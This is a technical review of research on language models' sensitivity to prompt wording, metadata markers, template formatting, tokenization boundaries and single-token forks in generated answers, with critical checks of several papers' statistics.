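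To get these three texts, however, they amplified the marker. The method runs the network with and without the marker and exaggerates the difference between the two logits for each token:

$$u=u_{\text{without}}+\gamma\,(u_{\text{with}}-u_{\text{without}})$$

At $\gamma=1$, the formula gives the same result as adding the marker. If a word's logit is 1 without the marker and 2 with it, $\gamma=1.5$ raises it to 2.5. The difference between two words' logits is the log-odds of one against the other, so the formula in effect multiplies the marker's weight as evidence by $\gamma$.

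One example of the effect of $\gamma$ uses the prompt "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", preceded by a label for a fashion blog. At $\gamma=1$, which is the plain marker, the model completes the sentence with a sensible political reason and only then turns to Roman clothing. At $\gamma=2$, Caesar dies because "of his taste in makeup", and at $\gamma=4$ because he wore too much jewellery.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a chat model, rate continuations of 50 prompts on health and 50 on history from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence and relevance. In models trained with a given type of marker, adding a suitable marker of that type changed the average rating by between −0.12 and +0.31 points. Amplifying the marker by 1.5 raised the average by 0.5 to 1.8 points over no marker. The most striking examples in this literature therefore come from a stronger intervention than typing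 a few words at the start. The ratings also measure quality, which can stay the same when the subject changes.

Experiments with web addresses also show that attention is a poor guide to influence. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that much of the models' attention to an address went to the opening "https://", which is much the same for every page. Models trained with only that part in front of each text did no better on tests than a standard model.

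The text that follows a marker can also contradict it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Steerable by Design* that a few sentences in the style of Reddit can move a model into a "Reddit mode". Their model, Mancelle-3B, carries the control signal in a channel separate from the text. A separate network reads a list of features, drawn from 844 possible ones, that the next 256 or so tokens should or shouldn't have. The part of the model that writes the text can read this signal, but the text can't alter it.

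Mancelle-3B could be steered more strongly than comparable open models could with prompts or activation steering, and the steering withstood prompts optimised to undo it. A smaller version with 400 million parameters also beat a matched model that lacked the separate channel. This is good evidence that a lasting signal outside the text gives firmer control than words inside it. However, these experiments don't test the effect of a single early token, because the signal is renewed for every stretch of text.

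### Ordinary words in models trained without codes

Most people start a prompt with a title, a name or a word such as "Write", not a control code. Most of what CTRL and its successors show about control codes depends on the models' special training. But two of the experiments above also tested a standard model for comparison, and those results are more relevant to ordinary prompts.

Gao and colleagues compared a standard model with one trained with web addresses. They sampled 4,096 texts from each model with no prompt, and another 4,096 with en.wikipedia.org as the whole prompt. The address lowered the average toxicity of the texts from both models, but by more in the model trained with addresses. A standard model has presumably seen many web addresses in ordinary pages, so it can learn what tends to follow them.

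Addresses had little effect on the same standard model's score on test questions. Adding addresses invented to suit each test, such as one for a fictional quiz site, raised its average score from 55.7% to 55.8%, and that of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%. Each question came after five worked examples, which leave little doubt about the kind of text, so the theory predicts a weaker effect than for an address on its own. Part of the difference between the two results may also come from measuring tone in the earlier test and accuracy in this one.

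In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) ran a larger test with natural words. They wrote 1,700 multiple-choice questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and asked each one twice, with a different country and continent in the prompt each time. They counted a switch when the model's scores moved towards the right answer for each country. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on unlabelled news articles switched on 21.4% of the pairs, compared with 24.1% when it was trained with the web address, country and continent before each article.

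So nearly nine-tenths of the effect was there without the special training. More surprisingly, the effect was small. The country changes the correct answer in every pair, yet the models failed to switch on more than three-quarters of them, so they were too insensitive to an important word. The rate for the unlabelled model was only 6.0% at 1 billion parameters, so today's much larger models probably switch far more often. Changing the country also changes the meaning of the prompt, as putting Billy in a spaceship does, and naming a different census agency changes a fact but not the kind of text.

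Phrases that name a source also seem to work in ordinary prose. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Weller and others in which adding words such as "according to Wikipedia" to the prompt improved models' performance, which is also a measure of quality.

The effect of codes may be a poor guide to the effect of ordinary words, even as an upper limit. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained on artificial languages with and without metadata. The models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. A model that has always had a label may learn less about the clues in the words themselves, so an ordinary first word could have more influence in a standard model than in one like CTRL.

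The two sorts of model are also becoming less distinct. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers began each training text with its content type, language, domain and source in readable words. For such a model, "Book" or "Code" at the start of a prompt might act as a control code, even if the user doesn't intend it.

These experiments show that training can make a token carry information about the kind of text, and that some natural markers carry it without special training. They don't show that ordinary first words usually carry it, because none of them changes one ordinary opening word, title, byline or role label in a standard model's prompt and counts how often the subject, genre or persona of the continuation changes.

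A study of that question would need to test many words and sample many continuations for each. Suppose one opening leads to science fiction in 10% of continuations and a variant leads to it in 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 700 continuations of each opening. A single pair of contrasting examples can't establish such a difference, but current models can easily generate the number required.

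## Experiments that reword the prompt

Control codes and web addresses give a model information about the text that should follow. Most other experiments change a prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, such as a synonym or a line break, and check whether the model still answers correctly. These experiments show how stable a model's choices are, but they provide little evidence about whether it would start writing a different kind of text, because a model that switches from option B to option A is still writing about the same subject.

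### The first large studies

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. A test question usually reaches a model inside a *prompt template*, the fixed wording and layout around it, for example "Passage: (text) || Answer: (text)". Their program, FormatSpread, has lists of alternatives for the capitalisation of the field names (here "Passage" and "Answer"), the separator after each name, the spacing between fields, and the numbering style of the options, such as (A), [A] or Roman numerals. The names themselves stay the same, so every version means the same thing.

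There are too many combinations to test each one in full, so FormatSpread takes a random selection and searches it with *Thompson sampling*, a method for finding the best of several options while spending few trials on the bad ones. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy, based on the right and wrong answers so far. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a new batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. It uses half of its budget to find the best format and half to find the worst. The difference in accuracy between the two is the *spread*.

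Sclar and colleagues tested this on 53 tasks, with 10 random formats for each. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, about ten times the median, for LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023. In a separate run with GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. The spread persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and training on instructions. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 led the other by at least 2 points under one format, switching to a different format gave the other version a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time.

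Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording instead. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for each task and had people discard the bad paraphrases, which left about 200 per task. The whole study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million answers. It asked whether different paraphrases rank the models in the same order, using a statistic called Kendall's $W$:

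$$W=\frac{S}{S_{\max}},\qquad S=\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2$$

Here $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model $i$ gets, and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. The divisor $S_{\max}$ is the value of $S$ when every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order. If two paraphrases rank three models in the same order, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, so $S$ and $S_{\max}$ are both 8 and $W$ is 1. If the second paraphrase reverses the order, all three sums are 4, and $W$ is 0.

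On ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without the letter "l", $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. One model ranked first on a task under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing the single word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

Examples like these look extreme partly because they were selected. With 200 paraphrases there are nearly 20,000 pairs, and each score came from only 100 questions, so some pairs will differ widely by luck. But a test that considered all the paraphrases together, rather than only selected pairs, found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

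*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) tested how changes to a prompt affect models that label data. Minor variations changed a considerable share of the labels, but most of them left accuracy about the same. Larger additions did more damage. Two well-known *jailbreaks*, texts meant to get round a model's safety training, made ChatGPT refuse about 90% of the labelling requests.

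Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, such as a comma, a line break or a hash sign. Scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, could vary by as much as 23% either way. By choosing the character, they could put any of the compared models in first place. Naming the separator in the prompt made the models more robust, which suggests that some errors occurred because the models had trouble identifying where one example ended and the next began.

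### Scoring answers by meaning

Most of these scores came from mechanical rules. Mizrahi and colleagues, for instance, required an exact match with the expected string on two of their three sets of tasks. If a paraphrase leads a model to write "The answer is Paris" instead of "B", such a rule can count a correct answer as wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from these rules. They ran seven models on six tests, with 12 templates for each, and scored the answers in two ways.

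For multiple-choice questions, the mechanical method takes the option with the highest probability of being the next piece of text as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. The other method lets the model write freely, and a second language model then decides whether the answer means the same thing as the correct one.

The choice of method made a huge difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under mechanical scoring, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The rankings of the models also became more stable. This table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse:

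| Test | Models compared | Mechanical scoring | Scoring by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH the mechanical method was already good, because it used algebra software to recognise different ways of writing the same answer. This supports Hua and colleagues' argument that bad scoring rules are to blame. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the correlation reached only 0.50, so the template still affected which model scored higher.

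One number in the paper is wrong. The text gives Gemma-2's accuracy under the judge a range of 0.17, or 17 percentage points, but 12 scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. The paper's table gives a standard deviation of 0.46 points, which limits the range to about 2.3 points. The 0.17 may be a misprint for 0.017, which would fit the table.

The two methods also differ in that one measures the next-token distribution and the other measures the finished answer. The comparison therefore shows that wording can strongly affect the next token without much affecting the outcome, for example by changing whether the answer starts with "Sure" or "Certainly".

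Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is strong for the average scores of the seven models they tested. But they didn't rerun the older and mostly weaker models from earlier studies, some of which may really have failed to understand certain prompts, so we don't know how much of the 76-point gap was a scoring error.

### Stable averages and changing answers

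To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each test, under all 12 templates. The people and the judge mostly agreed. On 73% of the questions, the 12 answers were either all right or all wrong. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share of questions with a consistent result was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond.

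Twelve templates give a model many chances to slip, so 27% overstates the effect of rewording a question once. The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.81 for all 300 questions, which implies that two templates picked at random disagreed on at most about 9% of them. For GPQA Diamond, the limit is about 16%. These rates are modest but much higher than a standard deviation of half a point would suggest.

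An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Question | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right |
| 3 | right | right | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The score stays the same even though the result changes on three of the five questions. In a large test, the score can stay nearly the same even if the gains and losses don't cancel exactly. Suppose that switching templates changes the result on 100 of 1,000 questions, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The gains and losses will typically differ by about 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. On a test of that size, Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation would be compatible with about 40 changed results between any two templates.

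Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis mainly about training models to be less sensitive, measures this difference between questions and averages. The *local span* is the gap between the best and worst result on a single question, averaged over all questions. The *global span* is the gap between the average scores of the best and worst templates. Sadrieh combines them into an interaction fraction:

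$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}$$

In the table above, the local span is 3/5, the global span is 0 and $\rho$ is 1. If template C had failed on questions 2, 3 and 4 while A and B got them right, both spans would be 3/5 and $\rho$ would be 0. So $\rho$ is the share of the variation that no fixed ranking of templates can explain.

Across 11 tests and four models, comparing only the best and worst templates would miss an average of 54% of the variation. The share was above 70% on tasks that ask whether a statement follows from a text or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely ending for a passage, because a few templates were bad for nearly every question.

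The 54% is a share of the total variation, so it can be high even if that total is tiny. Random changes would also raise it, since they nearly cancel in the averages, so it doesn't show that certain templates suit certain questions for any understandable reason. Sadrieh's main score also counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, which is open to the objection that Hua and colleagues raise. Sadrieh had fine-tuned all four models, which have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

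A model that answers one wording consistently may still answer another differently. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which models picked the top 20 genes from a table of experimental results. Two similar prompts, applied to the same data, produced lists that ranged from nearly identical to barely overlapping, depending on the model. Some models gave very different lists for the two prompts even though each prompt produced nearly the same list every time it was run, so random sampling was not the main cause. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the change may have been a reasonable response to the instructions. Still, a biologist who ran only one of the prompts several times would get a misleading impression of how certain the list was.

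### What changes inside the model

When a model gives the same answer to a reworded prompt, it may have computed that answer similarly or quite differently. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which by splitting the log-odds $v$ that the model gives to the correct answer into contributions from groups of words.

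Take the phrase "green hand", which Qin and colleagues use as an idiom for a beginner. Neither word alone suggests a beginner, but the pair does. To measure the effect of the pair, one masks words and records the output each time:

$$I_{\{\text{green, hand}\}}=v(\text{both})-v(\text{green})-v(\text{hand})+v(\text{neither})$$

Suppose the four log-odds are 1, −2.5, −2.8 and −3 (invented numbers). The interaction is then 1 + 2.5 + 2.8 − 3 = 3.3, so the two words together raise the log-odds by much more than the sum of their separate effects. The same method works for larger groups of words, and the contributions of all groups add up exactly to the model's output.

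In one example, the model is asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from dogs to chickens. The contribution of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, going from 0.62 to 0.61, but the contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, which suggests that the "not" no longer affected the model's answer.

Many contributions changed even when the answer didn't. In the cases Qin and colleagues illustrate, 60% to 80% of the important interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. They then compared 50 open models on a scale where 0 means no change and 2 means every important interaction reversed its sign. The scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. Models trained to follow instructions generally scored lower than base models, and adding a single worked example to the prompt also reduced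 the score substantially.

These numbers probably exaggerate how much the model's reasoning changes. A contribution that is strong under one template and near zero under the other scores almost 2, whatever caused the difference. Computing the contributions also requires giving the model text with words masked out, which it rarely or never saw in training. The contribution of eight words combines 256 separate outputs, so small changes in each can add up to a large one, which may partly explain why interactions among many words were the least stable. The finding is better evidence that different balances of influences can produce the same answer than that the model is close to switching answers.

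Liu and Chu approached the question through the network's *hidden state*, the vector of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the states after two prompts with the same meaning, and $y$ the correct next token. For small differences, they derive this limit:

$$|\log p(y\mid h_1)-\log p(y\mid h_0)|\;\lesssim\;\|\nabla_h\log p(y\mid h_0)\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\|$$

The first factor on the right, the length of the gradient, measures how steeply the log probability can change as the state moves. The second is the distance between the two states. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together in most of its layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive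 because they push equivalent prompts apart.

An upper bound can't establish that by itself, because the actual change also depends on the angle between the step and the gradient. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 70 apart, the bound on the change in log probability is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But in a space of 2,500 dimensions, a step in a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so the typical change in log probability would be about 0.14, or a 15% change in the probability. The formula is also an approximation for nearby states, and it's doubtful that states 70 apart count as nearby.

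As further evidence, Liu and Chu report that within each family of models, those with a higher bound changed their answers more often from template to template. They also ran one of two prompts up to a certain layer, replaced its hidden state with the other prompt's, and ran the remaining layers. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a factor of about 12 in probability. The gap fell to 1.66 when the state was replaced a quarter of the way through the network, to 1.06 when it was replaced halfway through, and to 0.73, a factor of about 2, when it was replaced three-quarters of the way through.

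This shows that the difference in hidden states produces the effect, which the bound alone does not show. It doesn't show that the distance between the states matters more than the direction of the difference, because the replacement removes both. Some reduction was also to be expected, since copying one prompt's hidden state into another run should make the outputs more alike.

Their analysis of the output scores found that, in nearly every model, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's score than the question did. A simpler explanation is that the templates end differently. Some of the 12 end with "Answer:" and others stop after the last option. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" and much less natural after a list of options, whatever the question is. Hua and colleagues showed that such shifts in the next token needn't affect the answer that a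 model finally writes.

### Where in the prompt the change comes

The theory of attention predicted that an edit near the start or end of a prompt should matter more than one in the middle. Liu and Chu compared synonyms in the two halves of a template. In the first half, they changed the "helpful" in "You are a very helpful AI assistant" to words such as "useful" or "smart". In the second half, they made swaps such as "suitable answer" for "correct answer". They then measured how far each swap moved the hidden state:

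| Model family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Half where a swap moved the state further |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4 to 1.4 | second half at every size |
| GPT-2 | small, medium, large | first half in small and medium, second in large |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.5 to 4 | second half in the two smaller models, first in the largest |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 and 3 | second half at 1 billion, about equal at 3 billion |

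These results show no general advantage for early words. In the two newer families, the first half matters more as the models grow, but the largest of them has only 4 billion parameters. Each half also had only three swaps, and "smart" may differ from "helpful" by more than "suitable" does from "correct". The type of change mattered too. Typos usually moved the state further than stray spaces and punctuation did, probably because a typo breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Replacing words with synonyms moved it least.

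The evidence is clearer for the very end of a prompt. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied strings of apparent gibberish that make a model write the same thing as an ordinary prompt. An algorithm finds these strings by starting with ten tokens and replacing them until the model produces the desired continuation word for word. The researchers then deleted tokens one at a time, and tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones.

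Many tokens were unnecessary. In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the continuation, and half of the remaining tokens had at least 15 substitutes that also left it unchanged. Deleting the last token, however, almost always changed the continuation, and nearly every replacement changed it completely. Ordinary prompts showed some of the same patterns.

The last token has such a strong effect partly because the next word has to fit it grammatically. One of the ordinary prompts used by Rakotonirina and colleagues ends with "causing the body's immune cells to", and the model continues "attack the body's own tissues". If "to" became "of", the sentence would have to continue differently, but it could still be about the immune system. They counted changes in continuations about eight tokens long, so we can't tell from their results how often the topic changes.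 They also mostly used base models, in which the user's last word is the last token of the input. In a chat model, that word probably matters less because the marker for the assistant's turn comes after it.

Even whether a prompt ends in the middle of a token can change what the model writes next. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt ending in "natural language processin". Any reader would add a "g", but a small Llama model gives "g" a probability of only 0.002. In its training data, "processing" was always a single token, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" were evidence that the word was not "processing".

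This illustrates the theory's account of evidence, because the way the text is divided into tokens carries information even though the visible text hasn't changed. It also explains the common advice not to end a prompt with a space, since in many models the space belongs to the start of the next word's token.

English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending their prompts with a complete word. Chinese has no spaces between words, and Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of its word boundaries fall inside a token. In program code, over half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fall inside a token for all but one of the models they examined. They tested the effect by asking models to repeat a sentence and supplying the beginning of the repetition. When that beginning ended inside a token, accuracy was 60% to 95% lower than when it ended at a token boundary, and the correct next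 token was typically about a thousand times less probable. Larger models did no better and often did worse.

A word's function in the prompt can matter more than its position. Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, used gradients to estimate how much each token affected the output. On average, instruction tokens had more effect than tokens in the sentence the model had to judge. This is unsurprising, since a word such as "not" in an instruction can change the task, but it means that comparing early and late words is fair only if they have similar functions.

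### Whether larger models are less sensitive

Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity to prompt wording declines as models grow. Qin and colleagues found that within each model family, larger models had more stable interactions between words. Sclar and colleagues found that larger models were still sensitive, as did Su and colleagues. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and others in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters to 0.156 for the one with 70 billion.

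Results are just as divided for models that also take images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested how the format of a question about a picture affects accuracy. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the variation fell from 7.1 percentage points in the smaller model to 2.6 in the larger one, but in Gemma-3 it rose from 3.9 to 5.9. *Promptception* (2025) found that an open model with 1 billion parameters was very sensitive, models with 8 and 38 billion were about equally stable, and the leading commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were more sensitive than the mid-sized open ones. The paper suggests that training the commercial models to follow instructions closely, which users normally want, also makes them respond more to details of wording.

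In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), models watched a recorded attempt at a task and scored how well it went. Rewording the task description led to contradictory scores more often in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family. *SyPS* (2026) measured how models reacted to social cues that might tempt them to agree with the user. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reacted least, but models with 7 to 14 billion differed so much from each other that size was a poor predictor of the reaction. Such cues also give the model information about the user, so they aren't purely changes of wording.

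The studies disagree partly because they measure different things, and probably also because larger models usually get more questions right. Two templates that each give 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of the questions, whereas two that each give 60% can disagree on as many as 80%. So a model can appear more stable just because the test is easy for it. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and sensitivity when they sampled the answers, and −0.55 with greedy decoding. They changed the sentence that the model had to judge, and some changes may have altered the right answer. But *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable under small changes in wording.

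To separate the effect of model size from that of question difficulty, researchers would need to compare models on questions that each gets right about equally often. The distinction may not matter to a user with a fixed set of tasks, because a model that rarely makes mistakes on them can't change many correct answers to wrong ones when the prompt is reworded.

There is little evidence on recent commercial models. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* reports substantial variation between prompt formats for models in the GPT-5.2 family. In the test of recorded attempts, letting the model reason before scoring made GPT-5.1 more consistent across wordings but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less consistent. Both results concern images or recordings, and neither covers the strongest models of late 2026. Researchers could easily repeat Hua and colleagues' check on those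 models, using questions hard enough that the models still get many wrong.

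## Runs of one prompt that part at a single generated token

Sampling can give different answers to the same prompt. If one random draw decided the answer, a researcher should be able to find that draw by going back through the finished answer, replacing one token at a time and letting the model continue from there. Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, the source of the two stories about Billy.

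### Swapping one token at a time

Their method, Forking Paths Analysis, starts from one answer written with greedy decoding, the *base answer*. At each position, the program lists up to ten tokens the model might have written there, leaving out any with a probability below 5%. For each listed token, it keeps the base answer up to that position, adds the token and has the model write 30 continuations. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracts the final answer from each continuation. Analysing one base answer takes about a million tokens, which cost $2 at the time.

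This gives an outcome distribution $o_{t,w}$ for each candidate token $w$ at position $t$. Weighting these by the tokens' probabilities gives the outcome distribution for the position as a whole:

$$o_t=\sum_w p(w\mid x_{<t})\;o_{t,w}$$

If $o_{t,w}$ differs greatly between two tokens, the choice between them matters. An abrupt change in $o_t$ from one position to the next means that the base answer has just forked.

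In the paper's main example, the model has to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, which is also the most common outcome up to token 34. At that token, the base answer begins the actress's name with "Mia", and nearly every continuation from there ends with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. With "Robin" in the same place, the outcomes are completely different. The model later states wrongly that Sara appeared in a certain film, but its answer was already settled by then. The model's confidence would have been near 100% if measured at the end, while the estimate from the first token was about 40%.

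Greedy decoding missed the most common answer because it picks the most probable token at each step and doesn't add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. As an invented example, suppose the next token is "Mia" with a probability of 40%, "Robin" with 35% and "actually" with 25%, and that both "Robin" and "actually" always lead to Robin Tunney. Greedy decoding writes "Mia", although 60% of sampled runs would end with Robin Tunney.

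To find such forks automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each $o_t$ to one number, its straight-line distance from the distribution at the start. They fit a *change-point model* to the resulting curve, which describes it as straight segments with possible breaks between them. They count an answer as having a change point if the data favour at least one break over none by more than 9 to 1.

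Reducing the outcomes to one number can hide a fork. If they start at 50/50, a jump from 90/10 to 10/90 leaves the distance from the start at 0.57, so the curve doesn't move. The model used to detect breaks also tended to mistake tiny fluctuations for breaks when the outcomes barely changed. To counter this, the researchers added noise and tuned a setting by hand, so the percentages below depend somewhat on those choices.

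### How many answers fork, and where

The study covered seven tasks with 30 questions each, except that HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, probably had about 54. (The paper mentions 18 questions for each of three levels of difficulty, and the reported 32% isn't a possible share of 30.)

| Task | What the model has to do | Answers with a change point | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
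| CoinFlip | say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA | solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | solve maths word problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | combine facts to answer a question | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | write a five-sentence story | 7% | 0.27 |

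The high figure for LastLetter is less striking because, in many of those answers, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final string of letters, and an answer naturally becomes certain once the model states it. A physics question from MMLU shows the same pattern. The model had written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, but the next sentence gave the result as 9.8. The digit 9 had a probability of 54% there and the digit 8 had 29%. This is a real fork, and it gives the user a wrong answer, but it is a slip in copying out a result rather than an early choice that changes the reasoning.

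Forks at harmless-looking tokens are more surprising. At the start of one GSM8k answer, the most common outcome was the correct one, $21. After the words "weekly consumption", the most common final answer was $504 if the next token was "by", and $3,528 if it was an opening bracket, which added nothing the calculation needed. Since 504 is 24 times 21 and 3,528 is 7 times 504, the model may have wrongly multiplied by the hours in a day and, after the bracket, also by the days in a week.

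In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most forks fell in the middle of the answer, perhaps where one step of the reasoning ended and another began. AQuA, MMLU and LastLetter also had many near the end. Forks didn't cluster at the start, though LastLetter had more early ones than the other datasets. The correlation between a token's probability and its chance of being a change point was close to zero and slightly positive, so looking for unlikely words in an answer is a poor way to find its forks.

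The story task is the only one of the seven without a correct answer, and it had a change point in only 2 of 30 cases. With so few stories, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 22%. The outcome drifted gradually from one ending to the other more often than in the other tasks. Many tokens with small effects can produce such a drift. If 30 tokens each add 0.1 to the log-odds of an ending, its probability rises from 50% to 95% without any single token deciding it.

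This is a problem for the paper's general conclusion that language models are often a single token away from saying something very different. The evidence comes almost entirely from questions with a short final answer. But the 7% doesn't show that open-ended text is stable either, because the task wasn't very open. The prompt supplied the first sentence and required the story to end with one of two given sentences, and the label recorded only which ending the model used. A story could hardly have turned into science fiction under those rules, and the label wouldn't have shown it if it had. Bigelow and colleagues never ran the hotel and spaceship openings. Their method would work on free stories if someone labelled each continuation by subject or genre.

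### The chance of avoiding every fork

A change point appears only if the base answer itself takes the fork. Suppose a token with a probability of 6% would have led to a completely different answer, but the base answer has another token. The average $o_t$ moves by at most 0.06, which a change-point model will probably miss. To catch such cases, Bigelow and colleagues borrowed *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live. The *hazard* $h_t$ at a position is the total probability of the alternatives whose outcome distribution is more than 0.6 from that of the base token, in straight-line distance. The chance of getting through $T$ tokens without drawing one of them is:

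$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

The preprint gives a different formula, 1 minus the product of the hazards, and Bigelow and colleagues kept it in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They can't have used it to compute the paper's survival curves, which fall, as the standard formula requires. With a hazard of 2% at every token, the printed formula gives 0.98 after one token and 0.9996 after two, so survival would rise. The standard formula gives 0.96 after two tokens and 0.20 after 80.

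Bigelow and colleagues conclude from the low survival rates in the table that a text is unlikely to reach its end without a major shift. The CoinFlip survival rate of 0.20 casts doubt on this conclusion, because the task was easy for GPT-3.5 and most outcome distributions hardly moved from start to finish. Suppose 95% of sampled answers to a coin question are "No". A major shift then means reaching a point from which at least 42% of continuations answer "Yes". The share of "Yes" must average 5% over all runs, so at most 0.05/0.42 of them, or 12%, can reach such a point, and the survival rate should be at least 0.88.

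The two figures can differ because the formula multiplies hazards along the base answer, as if a run that drew a harmless synonym then returned to that answer. A real run continues from the different word along another path, where nobody measured the hazards. So $S(T)$ describes how many risky alternatives there are along the base answer, not the probability that an actual run draws one.

The outcome distributions may also be noisier than necessary. The paper's formula weights each sampled continuation by its probability, although probable continuations already appear more often in a sample. If the program used this formula, one very probable continuation could outweigh the other 29, and two tokens with the same effect could seem to lead to different answers.

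### How much of the variation was noise

Thirty continuations is a small sample in any case. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with far larger samples in *Forking Fast*, for which an AI agent did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. They used 100 exam questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 200 continuations for each candidate token (or sentence, for the reasoning model, whose answers are longer), and 1,000 for two questions. The full set totaled 1.77 billion tokens.

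With hundreds of continuations, most of the noise in the curves disappeared. The outcome distribution stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, with a few sharp jumps. The remaining noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as it would if random sampling were the only cause. Two independent sets of 200 continuations differed by a total variation distance of about 0.045. By the same rule, the samples of 30 in the 2024 study were noisy enough to make an ordinary token look mildly influential.

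Real forks remained, but they were rare. The paper's tests on larger forks used 35 questions with a jump of more than 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 with a jump of more than 0.20. So most tokens that a model is likely to write barely change its answer to an exam question. This behaviour is more orderly than the 2024 paper described when it called the dynamics of GPT-3.5 chaotic.

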